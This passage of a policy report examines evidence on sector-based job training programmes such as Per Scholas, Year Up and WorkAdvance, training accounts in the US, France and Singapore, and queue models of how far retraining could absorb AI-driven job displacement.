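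Per Scholas has the longest record in IT. Over ten years, people in its second trial earned about $42,000 more than the control group, for a course that costs $8,000 in today's money. In years nine and ten, the gain fell to between $2,000 and $2,500 a year, too small to distinguish from chance. Arnold Ventures, which funded the long follow-up, notes that the gap may really have narrowed, but estimates also become less precise over time.

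Project QUEST helps low-income people in San Antonio, mostly Hispanic women, study at community colleges for healthcare jobs such as nursing. The courses take one to three years. Participants earned less than the control group for the first two years, but 21% more by the sixth. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews research for the US education department, has questioned the evidence on both Project QUEST and Year Up, while Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* defends that evidence. The evidence for Project QUEST is weaker than that for Year Up because its trial was much smaller and took place in one city.

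The WorkAdvance trial tested whether other organisations could get similar results. Four providers followed the same model between 2011 and 2013, and their participants earned 13% more on average in the second and third years. The gain was 31% at Per Scholas and almost zero at St. Nick's Alliance in Brooklyn. Gains at Towards Employment in Ohio and Madison Strategies in Oklahoma were in between and not always statistically significant. Over five years, the benefits to society exceeded the costs everywhere except at St. Nick's.

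### Why the gains are larger

All these trials screened applicants before the lottery, so the control groups had passed the same tests and interviews. The gains therefore cannot come just from choosing able people. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) used the WorkAdvance data to test other explanations in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*

The evidence most strongly supports the idea that the programmes move people into better-paid fields. Two years after the lottery, 21% of the control group worked in the field their provider trained for, and the programme raised that share by 24 percentage points. Participants were also in occupations that paid 19% more on average. They worked only 5% more quarters than the control group but earned 13% more, so extra employment explains little of the gain. To account for all of it, the additional quarters would have had to pay about 2.6 times the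 usual amount.

The results at St. Nick's fit this explanation well. St. Nick's trained people to control pests, clean up environmental hazards and drive lorries with hazardous loads. More of its participants went into these fields, but the work paid about the same as the jobs they would otherwise have had.

Katz and colleagues also think it matters that the programmes teach skills many employers recognise. Firms provide too little of this training because rivals can hire the trainees. In the WorkAdvance trial, about 54% of the Per Scholas group gained a certificate relevant to IT, compared with 8% of the control group. The gains should last if employers generally fail to provide such skills, but if a programme is only meeting a temporary shortage, they should fade as other people train for the same jobs.

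Participants' earnings at Project QUEST and Year Up suggest that the gains last. The Per Scholas results that appeared after Katz and colleagues wrote their paper seem to fit a temporary shortage better. Both explanations can be true, since a certificate may be useful anywhere but lose some value as more people hold it.

Alternatively, coaching and placement help may produce the gains, and the training may add little. Towards Employment and Madison Strategies began by trying to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. Both found that this worked poorly and largely gave it up. Later participants, almost all of whom trained first, had larger gains, but the difference could be due to chance, and the providers had also become more experienced by then.

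### Larger effects for fewer people

Per Scholas and three other sector programmes admit about one in five applicants, according to The Stochastic Parrot's account of the review by Roodman and Massenkoff. Some of the other applicants probably withdraw rather than being rejected. According to the same account, the lifetime gain from sector programmes is $60,319 per person, more than four times the gain from ordinary training.

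Suppose 1,000 office clerks apply to a programme like Per Scholas, which admits 200 of them. If each of the 200 gains $4,200 a year, the ten-year average in the trial, the average gain across all 1,000 applicants is $840 a year. An ordinary training programme that took everyone would produce about the same average gain, $800 to $1,000 a year. The selective programme would cost $1.6 million instead of $13 million, so it is much better value. But the 800 clerks it turned away would get nothing from it, and a retraining entitlement is supposed to give every eligible worker something.

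Year Up has the largest gains and unusually thorough screening, so larger effects do seem to conflict with wider reach. It also offers paid internships and trains people for well-paid fields, which makes it hard to say how much the screening contributes. All four WorkAdvance providers screened their applicants too, but their results ranged from almost nothing to 31%, so careful selection is not enough to make a programme work.

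Defenders of screening say that it matches people to suitable courses. Per Scholas rejects overqualified applicants, which would make little sense if it only wanted graduates with good results. The lottery results also count against the idea that the programmes only choose people who would have done well anyway. Year Up's evaluators at Abt Global suspect that screening for "ability to benefit" is one reason for the programme's success. WorkAdvance providers required reading and maths at levels from sixth to tenth grade, so someone who fails the test for an IT course might qualify for one in manufacturing.

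This is a good defence of the trial results, but it does not solve the problem of reach. No trial has offered places at random to people the screens reject, so nobody knows how much, if anything, they would gain. Matching helps them only if another good course nearby has places.

Even the applicants these programmes admit are not typical of workers exposed to AI. More than three quarters were Black or Hispanic, most had no degree and most were out of work when they applied. The average age in the Per Scholas trials was 31 to 33. Participants in the first trial had earned an average of $10,833 in the previous year, so they had a lot to gain from an ordinary IT job.

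In years seven and eight of the second trial, the Per Scholas group earned about $41,000 on average, including people with no work. A similar course might bring a clerk who has lost a $40,000 job back to roughly the old salary, which would be a good result but would take years. According to Work Shift's summary of the review, sector programmes were not designed for skilled professionals.

### Why copies often fail

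The best-known failure was the attempt to copy the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, California. CET taught young people in a setting like a workplace, let them move on as they mastered each skill and involved local employers. Two studies in the late 1980s found large gains, and the US Department of Labor then paid to have the model copied elsewhere. MDRC, a research organisation that runs trials of social programmes, recounts this in *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World*. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the copies failed at all of the more than a dozen sites.

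Year Up had a similar experience when it made large changes to its own model to cut costs. A trial of the cheaper version, the Professional Training Corps, found no effect on earnings or college enrolment after three years. This is a warning for anyone who wants to expand these programmes quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) recommends both shorter routes into jobs and fidelity to the original model, which are difficult to combine.

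A provider's experience appears to matter a great deal. Of the providers in the WorkAdvance trial, Per Scholas had run sector programmes for years, while Towards Employment and Madison Strategies were starting almost from scratch. St. Nick's had offered vocational training for ten years, but not the full model. Roodman and Massenkoff's review concludes that a provider can need years to build relationships with employers and learn to judge which skills the local area needs. Both of Per Scholas's trials took place in the Bronx, so they do not show whether it can succeed in a new area. A trial at its sites outside New York is under way.

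Local demand also limits what a provider can achieve. Trainees may take jobs that other applicants would have got, and a lottery trial does not measure those losses. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment by Bruno Crépon and co-authors, in which the gains from job search help for young unemployed people came partly at the expense of other jobseekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sector programmes reduce the problem by choosing growing fields, which works only where some field nearby is growing.

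### Some of the target jobs are now exposed to AI

Several of the successful programmes trained people for office and computer work. The trial that first tested Per Scholas also included Jewish Vocational Service in Boston, which prepared people for clerical and medical office jobs in about 20 weeks. Its participants earned at least 27% more than the control group in the second year. The same course could now lead to one of the more vulnerable occupations, because medical secretaries are highly exposed to AI and have little adaptive capacity.

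Per Scholas graduates typically work as help-desk technicians, who answer users' questions and guide them through repairs. This work resembles that of customer service representatives, which is highly exposed to AI. Field technicians may be safer because physical repairs are harder to automate.

Year Up has a more serious problem. It places people in their early twenties in entry-level IT and finance jobs, the kind of AI-exposed work for which firms now hire fewer young people. If employers want fewer beginners, they will probably also want fewer interns, and Year Up would lose both placements and part of its funding.

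Sector programmes can change direction. Per Scholas taught mainly computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills in the 2010s, and its trainees made large gains in both periods. The employers it works with would probably tell it early if they needed fewer help-desk staff. Moving to a different field would take longer because it would need new employers. Other programmes already train people for less exposed work, including nurses at Project QUEST and construction workers at a partnership of employers and unions in Wisconsin.

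The trials are too old to show whether AI has reduced the gains. The ten-year follow-up of Per Scholas covers earnings only until about mid-2023, and no placement results from 2025 or 2026 appear to have been published for people trained in IT support or financial operations. The nearest evidence comes from WIOA, where Hyman and colleagues found smaller gains among trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations.

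## Whether retraining could absorb a rapid AI-driven transition

Retraining could help some of the workers displaced in a slow AI transition, but it could not absorb a rapid one. If courses worked as well as the average American programme, offering them to a million displaced workers would put only 20,000 to 30,000 more people in work. A sudden wave of layoffs would probably also make each course less useful, because more people would compete for the same training places and jobs.

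### Training a million displaced workers

The average cost and gains per place offered in Anthropic's review of American trials give these rough totals for a million displaced workers:

cost = 1,000,000 × $13,000 = $13 billion

additional people in work = 1,000,000 × 2% to 3% = 20,000 to 30,000

additional earnings = 1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 billion a year

The government would recover more than half of the $13 billion cost through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, leaving a net cost below $6.5 billion. But it would pay the full amount early and recover the money over several years, while layoffs were already reducing its tax revenue. The full cost is between $430,000 and $650,000 for each additional person in work, and the net cost is less than half of that. Some trainees would also earn more in jobs they would have found anyway, a benefit the employment figure leaves out.

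Most of the million would not stay unemployed. Suppose, for illustration, that 600,000 would find work within two years without help. If the government offered training to the whole million, between 620,000 and 630,000 would find work in that time, leaving at least 370,000 without a job.

The calculation depends on two main assumptions. The first is that displaced office workers would gain as much as the trial participants, who were mostly young or on low incomes. Office workers might gain more, since Hyman and colleagues found large returns for trainees from exposed jobs. But even if the effect on employment were three times the trial average, only 60,000 to 90,000 more people would be in work. The second assumption is that a programme for a million people would work as well as one for a few hundred. This is doubtful because copies of successful programmes have often failed.

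*The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a separate review by the Inter-American Development Bank of 40 programmes for unemployed people, suggests that the estimate of the average effect is about right. It finds that training raised the probability of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points, which would mean 26,000 more people in work for every million trained. However, the review counts people who took part, while the American figure counts everyone offered training.

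25,000 people are about 0.015% of the US labour force of about 170 million. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff write in the full review that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

### How many places exist now

The United States issues about 200,000 WIOA training vouchers a year at a cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each, according to Jacobs and Canedy. A million places would be five times the current number, and at $13,000 each they would cost 26 times as much. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati reports in *Too fast to adjust* (2026) that only 37,119 people in the displaced worker stream received training in the 2024 programme year. At that rate, training a million would take 27 years.

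Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The federal government spends $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, about twice the cost of a million training places, and colleges already teach millions of adults over 25. The country has also trained workers on a larger scale before. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, a response to fears of automation, trained 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972 (Jacobs 2025, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*). That was about 190,000 a year, in a labour force around half the size of today's.

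Governments find it hard to expand training for new occupations fast. In France, the number of courses rose quickly once an app made them easy to buy, but much of the growth was in driving lessons and short certificates. Training for a new occupation needs qualified instructors and often employers willing to take trainees, and sector programmes can take years to build up both.

### Queues and workers who give up

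Levy Yeyati models what happens when workers lose jobs faster than they can move into new ones. He compares two transitions that both end with AI doing 35% of all work. A tenth of that has already happened at the start, so automation still has to displace another 31.5% of the workforce.

Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. It takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. Displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slow transition and 8.75% in the fast one, or about 4.5 million and 15 million people a year in the United States.

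Displaced workers then join a queue, where they look for work, retrain or wait for a place on a course. The number who get through it each year depends on how many are waiting (U) and on the system's capacity (Z), the most people it can move into new jobs in a year:

people who find new work per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U / Z))

The 1.26 is the speed when the system is empty, and a worker then needs about nine and a half months on average. If capacity is 4.5 million people a year and a million people are waiting, the average wait is about 11 months. If 20 million are waiting, the system is working at almost full capacity and the average wait is about four and a half years, assuming the queue stays that long and nobody drops out.

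Many workers leave the queue. They occasionally get a chance to move onto disability benefits or retire early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than staying. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because the next pay cheque is further away. Pay in the new jobs also falls when many people finish retraining at about the same time.

| | Slow transition (14.6 years) | Fast transition (4.4 years) |
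|---|---|---|
| Workforce displaced per year at the peak | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same, with half the capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |

In the United States, 8% would be about 4 million people and 26% about 14 million. With half the capacity, 24.4% of workers leave even in a slow transition, so halving capacity does almost as much harm as speeding up the transition. A government that can't control how fast firms adopt AI could still reduce the damage by expanding capacity beforehand.

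Each displaced worker also makes the queue longer for everyone else. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings, of which about 1.2 years is the worker's own loss and 1.3 falls on other people in the queue. The cost to others drops to about 0.3 years if capacity doubles and rises to almost 1.9 if it halves. A firm that replaces its clerks at the peak does not pay the cost to others, so it may gain from automating immediately even when society would be better off if it waited. Five years after the peak, that cost has fallen to less than half a year, partly because Levy Yeyati gives less weight to later losses.

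A fast transition also has benefits, because productivity rises sooner. He estimates that the fast transition is worth its costs if the rest of the adoption raises labour productivity by at least 12%, or by at least 7.2% if the calculation gives some value to the free time of people who stop working. He compares these thresholds with three estimates of the productivity gain, 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest would justify the faster transition, and only if free time counts.

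### How much of the model rests on data

Levy Yeyati estimated how fast an uncongested retraining system works from about 90,000 records of displaced workers who trained under WIOA. The benchmark for how many people give up comes from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced workers. Among those who had either found a job or stopped searching, about 8% had left the labour force. The share was 4% among people under 35 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67, which suggests that older secretaries are more likely to give up.

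He then adjusted the model so that the slow transition reproduces this 8%. The figure therefore describes an ordinary job market, and he does not predict it for a slow AI transition, which could easily be worse. The useful result is the increase from 8% to 26%. That increase depends partly on how strongly people react to worse prospects, which he derived from research on longer unemployment benefits in 2007–11. He had to assume that a quarter of the people who stopped looking for work in that period never returned.

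The most important input, capacity, is an assumption. He set it equal to the peak number of workers displaced in the slow transition, and he says researchers still need to measure how quickly it can grow. The 35% share of work that AI eventually takes over is also an assumption. The productivity gain needed to justify the fast transition is 7.2% at that share, 3.8% at 25%, and 9.9% at 45%. If capacity grows by 5% a year, the required gain falls only from 7.2% to 6.5%.

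The capacity also covers every route back to work, including ordinary job search. In the United States, it would be about 4.5 million people a year, around 120 times the number of displaced workers who trained under WIOA. Most people in the queue would therefore never take a public course, and those who cannot get a place on one can still apply for jobs.

This limits what governments can learn from the model about retraining. A new training place adds to capacity only if it gets someone into work who would otherwise have kept waiting or given up. In the trials, this happened for two or three in every 100 people offered a place. The model is good evidence that the speed of the transition matters and that a crowded system harms people who would have coped in a less crowded one, but it is weaker evidence that more courses would solve the problem.

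### What a rush on French accounts would cost

France's training accounts could pay for a large increase in training without a new law, but the state has not set the money aside. Capus puts the total credit at 89.4 billion euros, against annual spending of about 2 billion. He argues that the state should treat the credit as an off-balance-sheet commitment, similar to a guarantee, because holders have already earned it and neither of the two bodies that run and finance the scheme has reserves to cover it.

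The government does not expect to pay out most of the existing credit. If people of each age keep using their accounts as they did in 2025, they will spend 22.6 billion euros of it by 2075, about a quarter of the total. The rest will lapse, since holders lose their credit at 67. But the forecast depends on take-up staying near 3% a year. Each additional percentage point would cost about 850 million euros a year, and a return to the 2021 rate of 5.2% would cost 2.2 billion. If mass layoffs raised take-up to 10%, the same cost per point would add 6 billion euros a year, three times what the scheme spends now.

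Funding for France's retraining entitlement would probably fall during a rapid AI-driven transition, because the payroll levy that pays for it shrinks when employers cut staff. The levy raised 6.8 billion euros in 2025 and also has to help pay for apprenticeships, which cost 9.7 billion. France compétences, the agency that receives the money, has needed state subsidies every year since 2022.

In the US, WIOA has a fixed budget, so if demand rises sharply, more workers go without training but the government's costs do not change. In France, the state bears the cost first, although ministers can pass some of it on to workers through charges and price ceilings, as they have done since 2024. France compétences' revised budget for 2026 gives the training accounts 1.36 billion euros, 31% less than they cost in 2025, even though the risk that the scheme will be needed is growing.

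### Fewer jobs for more trainees

Retraining can also help one worker at the expense of another, as Bruno Crépon and co-authors found with job search help in France. Their trial, published in 2013, randomly varied the share of young, educated jobseekers in each area who would get help, from none to all. Those without help did worse in areas where many others received it than in areas where nobody did. The gains for those who got help also faded, so the programme had little overall benefit.

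Ordinary training trials don't measure whether participants take jobs from other jobseekers. If a third of the 20,000 to 30,000 additional jobs calculated above would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers, the real gain would be 13,000 to 20,000. The French programme offered help with job search, not new skills. A course that qualifies a clerk for a nursing job that nobody else can fill takes nothing from other jobseekers, but a course that only makes her a better applicant for another office job may just move her ahead of someone else. Competition for jobs adds to the queue effect, which slows people down even when there are enough vacancies.

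In Levy Yeyati's model, even successful retraining lowers pay in the occupations that retrained workers enter, and pay falls further as more of them arrive. His formula implies that pay in these occupations is about 22% lower at the end of the slow transition than at the start, before counting any general rise in pay from higher productivity. Workers who already had those jobs would lose income too. In the fast transition, pay eventually falls by less, about 18%, but only because more people have left the labour force.

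Jacobs doubts there will be enough good jobs to retrain for. He points to evidence that workers displaced by industrial robots often moved into worse-paid service jobs, and argues that programmes with excellent results may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. He also thinks many people cannot or will not retrain, particularly those who are close to retirement or would have to give up a job to study.

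AI may also automate the target jobs while people are training for them. According to Jacobs, training organisations have trouble predicting what employers will need, and workers often move from one occupation at risk of automation to another. Under the 1962 act, men typically trained as machine shop workers, mechanics and welders, and women trained for clerical and administrative jobs. The women's courses probably made sense for decades, but secretaries and office clerks are now among the most vulnerable workers in the country. In a rapid transition, a trainee's new occupation could become similarly vulnerable within two or three years, before they had earned back the pay lost during the course. Training for physical or licensed work such as nursing reduces this risk but often takes longer.

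### How fast the transition might be

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If they are right, someone who starts a two-year course now could finish it after AI has surpassed the top experts in their field.

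These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and firms may take much longer to replace workers with it, as Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue, but think that changes in people and organisations will largely determine when it affects the economy. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much professional work is open-ended, which would give many accountants and managers more time to adapt, while office clerks may have less because a lot of clerical work is easier to check.

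Both views could be correct, since one is mainly about capability and the other about its effects. For retraining, the important factor is the time between the arrival of a capability and the layoffs that follow. A gap of ten or fifteen years would put the labour market close to Levy Yeyati's slow transition, and a gap of two or three years could put it close to the fast one.

The evidence on jobs so far favours a longer gap. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small, though it may explain part of the difficult market for new graduates. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the observed exposure study, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's chief executive,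 Dario Amodei, has predicted that unemployment could reach 20%. Low unemployment today does not refute that forecast, but it does mean that governments probably still have some time to expand training before they need it.

Policy researchers also disagree about how much to rely on training. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls "let's train everyone for the jobs of the future" an example of the search for a silver bullet. It sorts responses into four types: brakes on automation, steers that influence the choices of employers and workers, buffers such as unemployment benefits, and shifts in the role of paid work. Brakes are meant to allow more time, and the queue model supports this because a slower flow of displaced workers keeps waits short. However, a brake also delays productivity gains, so its value depends on how large those gains would be.

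In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) varies its policy recommendations with the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends grants for training that employers help to run. At about 10%, it would expand retraining along with temporary income support, and support rules, applied to all firms, to manage the pace of displacement. If unemployment exceeds historical peaks, it focuses on long-term income replacement for a large share of the workforce. It warns that if AI can substitute for people across most of the economy, retraining, job matching and help with moving may not be enough to restore full employment.

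The framework's middle level is the least convincing on retraining. At 10% unemployment, the United States would have about 8.5 million more unemployed people than at 5%. Offering each of them a training place would cost about $110 billion. If the training had the average effect found in trials, it would put 170,000 to 255,000 more people in work, lowering unemployment from 10% to about 9.9%.

### Slow, fast and near-total displacement

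Retraining entitlements suit workers best in a slow transition, where displacement spreads over a decade or more and unemployment stays fairly low. People can train before a layoff, new jobs have time to appear, and a worker whose course turns out badly still has another chance.

Most of the 6.1 million Americans in highly exposed occupations with little capacity to absorb a job loss are clerical workers. Offering all 6.1 million a retraining place over ten years would take 610,000 places a year, three times the current number of vouchers, and cost about $8 billion a year before tax and benefit savings. That expansion is feasible, but at the average trial effect it would raise the number in work by only 120,000 to 180,000, so the case for it depends on courses that do better than average. Most of the people who find new jobs would do so without a public course.

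If AI displaced large numbers of workers over three to five years, retraining could not absorb most of them. Reaching the same 6.1 million workers in three years would take about two million places a year, ten times the current number, while other displaced workers were also seeking places. Queues, competition for jobs and mistaken guesses about which occupations are safe would reduce the benefit of each place. Income support would have to be the main form of help. Training would still be worth paying for in fields that are short of staff, such as nursing and the skilled trades, provided colleges had expanded those courses before the layoffs began.

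In a rapid transition, France's accounts would have the advantage of speed. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) argues that help for workers displaced by AI must above all be fast, and that governments should avoid complicated approval processes. A French worker can book a course on the day of a layoff, while an American usually has to wait for a local office to decide. But the average balance pays for only a few weeks of study, and many workers would need a year or more.

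The outcome would also depend on whether the displacement was temporary. If new kinds of work followed, as they did after earlier technologies, people who trained during the worst years could benefit for decades. If demand for human work fell permanently, better-trained workers would mostly compete harder for the remaining jobs.

If displacement were near-total, with AI able to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, retraining would be ineffective however good the courses were, because there would be few jobs to train for. Some work might remain because people prefer a human to do it or because governments decide to pay for it. Anthropic suggests using part of the wealth that AI creates to fund more work with people and communities, in areas where the United States is already short of staff. Governments would still need to train people for those jobs, but the training could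 help only as many people as there were funded jobs.

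## Design changes the evaluations support

Researchers have tested only some of the changes now proposed for retraining entitlements. For displaced workers aged about 50, the best evidence supports wage insurance, which tops up their pay if they take a lower-paid job. A trial also supports larger awards for people who have already decided to train. Employer top-ups and apprenticeships have had encouraging results, but without a fair comparison group, and targeting workers by AI exposure is supported only by argument.

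### Larger credits for some workers

Most accounts hold too little to pay for retraining for a new occupation, so governments have given more to certain groups or plan to. France chooses these groups by schooling, Singapore by age and Germany by income.

France's higher annual training credit depends on schooling or disability, so a secretary with a vocational diploma gets the standard amount, however exposed her job is to AI. Workers with little schooling were probably still under-served in 2024 despite the higher rate, though the gap in use might have been wider without it.

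Singapore's Level-Up Programme, which began in 2024, gives citizens a S$4,000 training credit at 40. Since 2025 it has also paid people on selected full-time courses an allowance of half their previous average pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months. A secretary who earned S$4,000 a month would get S$24,000 over a one-year course, six times the credit. The allowance does much more than the credit to address the main problem, lost earnings, but half pay may still be too little for someone with no savings.

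The OECD's take-up figures for Singapore stop in 2018, so they cannot show whether the programme has drawn more people over 40 into training. Researchers could make a good evaluation by comparing people just under and just over the age limit, who are otherwise much alike. They would have to allow for 39-year-olds who put off training until they turn 40, as Dutch employers put it off until they could claim a tax deduction.

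Germany plans accounts for people on low incomes. Canada's means-tested pilot attracted many well-educated people with low earnings, and physical therapists were heavily over-represented among users of Germany's earlier half-price voucher. Low income is also a poor guide to AI exposure, since exposed workers tend to be better paid. Accounts for low earners would reach some office clerks, but would mostly serve purposes other than helping workers exposed to AI.

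The trials suggest that the timing of extra money matters as much as the amount. In the American experiment with training accounts, larger awards for a course people had already chosen probably raised their earnings, although compulsory counselling may have contributed. But doubling the value of Swiss vouchers made little difference overall, and French workers left almost all of their employers' penalty payments unspent. A government could therefore add money when a worker books a long course, instead of raising every balance.

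In France, about 233,000 of the courses people bought in 2025 led to a qualification on the main register. Adding 2,000 euros to each would cost about 470 million euros a year if demand did not rise. That is slightly more than the 410 million a year that France expects to save from its new ceilings on short certificates and skills assessments. Some of the extra money would go to people who would have taken the course anyway, but evidence from the Dutch teacher vouchers suggests that the share is lower for long programmes than for short ones.

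### AI exposure as a targeting rule

A government could instead give more to workers in occupations with high AI exposure. This would address the complaint that universal schemes spread money over people who face little risk, but exposure alone is a poor way to target the money. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. If a tenth of the exposed workers each claimed an extra $5,000, the government would spend about $18.6 billion. If claims were spread evenly, about $13 billion of that would go to workers in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity.

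Limiting the money to exposed occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity would cut the number of eligible workers to 6.1 million and the cost to about $3 billion. But a strict cut-off would misclassify some workers. Interpreters and translators have an exposure score of 82%, the highest of the occupations compared earlier, yet their capacity score of 29 would put them just outside the bottom quarter. Receptionists, at 30, would also miss out, while a secretary with large savings would qualify because her occupation does.

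Exposure scores also change with the AI model that rates the tasks, so a worker could lose the extra credit after an update even if her job had not changed. Only 22% of WIOA training records include the occupation codes needed to apply the rule. A graduate looking for a first job has no occupation to score.

The main alternative is to help people according to why they lost their jobs, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did for workers hurt by imports. Leibenluft concludes that it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, and it is harder to prove that AI caused a job loss than that imports did. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a policy brief from a research group on AI governance, recommends frequently collecting data on AI adoption and tracking job transitions more closely. It also suggests exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme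 that could expand as more workers are displaced.

Until better data exist, exposure scores seem better suited to deciding whom to contact than who is eligible, because a misdirected letter wastes little money, while a wrong eligibility decision can deny someone help.

### Employer and sector top-ups in France

French workers can spend their CPF accounts on any approved course, even one that has little to do with work. Everyone Capus interviewed for his Senate report wanted more co-funding, in which an employer, an industry training fund or a region adds money for courses it considers useful. Since the app's launch, France compétences has paid 91.5% of the cost of CPF courses, users 4.5% and co-funders only 4.1%. In 2025 only 17 outside funders had automated arrangements for adding money, among them five regions and eight industries.

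*Les dotations des employeurs sur les comptes personnels de formation (CPF)* (Diagne and Kayser, 2025), a study for the Caisse des Dépôts, examines the top-ups that employers made to personal training accounts between 2020 and 2023. In 2023, 8,648 employees (3.3 in every 10,000) received a top-up that their employer had offered or agreed with unions. These top-ups averaged 1,900 euros per employee. Reaching one employee in 100 with the same average amount would cost employers about 500 million euros a year, compared with the 16 million they paid in 2023.

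In 2023, 57% of the courses recipients took with this money led to a qualification on the main register, compared with 18% of those taken by all users who were not jobseekers. Recipients also cancelled half as often, and two thirds of them booked within 15 days of receiving the money.

These figures do not show that top-ups lead people to choose better courses. A qualification usually costs more than a short certificate, so people who want one are more likely to ask their employer for help. The quick bookings suggest that many recipients had chosen their course before the money arrived. They were also unusually well placed, as 95% had permanent contracts and two thirds were managers or in intermediate professions, such as technicians and supervisors. Among those who used the money, 72% had at least two years of higher education, compared with 37% of all CPF users.

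Diagne and Kayser then followed people who finished their course by the end of 2022. Of the 7,739 who had a job both at the time of purchase and a year after the course, 21% had changed employer and 17% had moved to another broad occupational group. Capus writes that the effect on careers appears significant. Diagne and Kayser say these data cannot support a causal conclusion, because there is no comparison group and an employer may pay for a course for someone it already plans to promote.

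Banking courses fit that explanation. Among people who took a course for bank managers, 32% changed occupational group but only 9% changed employer, which suggests that their own bank promoted many of them. Clerical, sales and service employees moved up fairly often, with 16% entering intermediate professions and 8% becoming managers, but they made up only about a seventh of those followed up. A promotion does not necessarily reduce AI exposure, since many management jobs score as high as office work.

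Top-ups reach some highly exposed industries. Insurers gave them to 41 in every 10,000 employees, other financial firms to 17 and computer services firms to 10. Firms with fewer than ten staff gave them to only 0.7 in every 10,000, so a bookkeeper in a small business has almost no chance of getting one. An employer that plans to cut clerical jobs also has little reason to pay for training that helps clerks leave.

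Capus proposes stronger incentives for employers and regions to contribute. A contribution of any size exempts the worker from the co-payment, and contributions of one euro are common. He suggests a minimum, for example 100 euros. He would also lift the ceiling on a course if a co-funder covered half of what the ceiling left the worker to pay, which would be 1,200 euros for the average solar panel course. He rejects making co-funding compulsory, because workers would need someone else's approval to train, as they did before 2018.

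Money from regions and industry funds looks more promising for displaced workers than money from their own employer, because a region can support moves into fields that are short of staff. So far this is only an argument. The approach also depends on funding, and Capus would set aside part of France compétences' revenue for top-ups only after the agency has eliminated its deficit.

### Paying providers by results

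Most governments pay for teaching whether or not trainees benefit. Under payment by results, part of the fee depends on whether trainees pass an exam, find a job or earn more. Lithuania's rule on dropouts is a mild form of this.

The main risk is that providers choose the people who are easiest to help, which could be simple to do. Jacobs and Canedy trained a computer model on WIOA records to predict whether a participant would do better after the programme, using information such as previous occupation, industry, age and local area. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% if it had predicted success for everyone. Previous occupation was the strongest predictor, and a provider can learn that from an application form.

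Suppose a provider earns $4,000 for each participant who has a positive outcome. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 65% of participants in their early twenties do, compared with 47% of those aged 60 to 64. At those rates, the provider can expect an average of $2,600 from each younger applicant and $1,880 from each older one, although the older one may need more teaching.

A government can adjust the fee for each group:

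fee for a success = target payment per person / expected success rate

To earn the same $2,600 from the older group, the provider would need about $5,530 per success. This higher fee would remove the advantage of choosing younger workers, but the provider could still pick the healthiest or most confident 60-year-olds. Britain tried adjusted fees in its Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017 and paid contractors mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. Government-commissioned evaluators found that contractors still gave priority to people closest to finding work.

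Paying providers when trainees' earnings rise can also reward providers for gains they did not cause, such as a trainee's recovery from a temporary fall in pay. Comparing trainees' earnings with those of similar people who did not train would be fairer, but it requires good records and a wait of several years, which small providers may be unable to afford. The evidence supports publishing results and tying a modest part of the fee to them more than it supports paying providers only for successes.

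### Apprenticeship and paid training at work

Apprentices learn on the job while an employer pays them, so they lose much less income than full-time students. They start with a job, which avoids the risk of training for an occupation that is not hiring, and employers shape what they learn.

Jacobs and Canedy compared types of WIOA training by the share of people with a positive score on their index of pay and routine work.

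| Type of help | Share with a positive score | Approximate number of people scored |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58% | 126,000 |
| Classroom training for an occupation | 59% | 46,000 |
| Paid on-the-job training | 61% | 15,000 |
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% | 1,900 |
| Training customised for an employer | 71% | 2,400 |
| Job readiness training (such as interview skills) | 73% | 56 |

The top result is very weak evidence because it rests on about 56 people. Apprenticeship and customised training have larger samples, and Jacobs and Canedy conclude that governments should support both. But ordinary on-the-job training did only slightly better than no training, so employer involvement is not enough by itself.

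Apprentices were more likely to improve their position, but their average wage score was the same as that of people who received no training, and on average they did not move to less routine work. Apprenticeship may therefore be a good way to get people into steady work without making that work any safer from automation.

The apprentices were also a selected group, because an employer had to want to hire them and they had to be willing and able to start. Jacobs and Canedy found a positive effect when they matched apprentices with similar participants, but they warn that matching cannot account for traits such as motivation. This evidence is weaker than that from the lottery trials of sector programmes.

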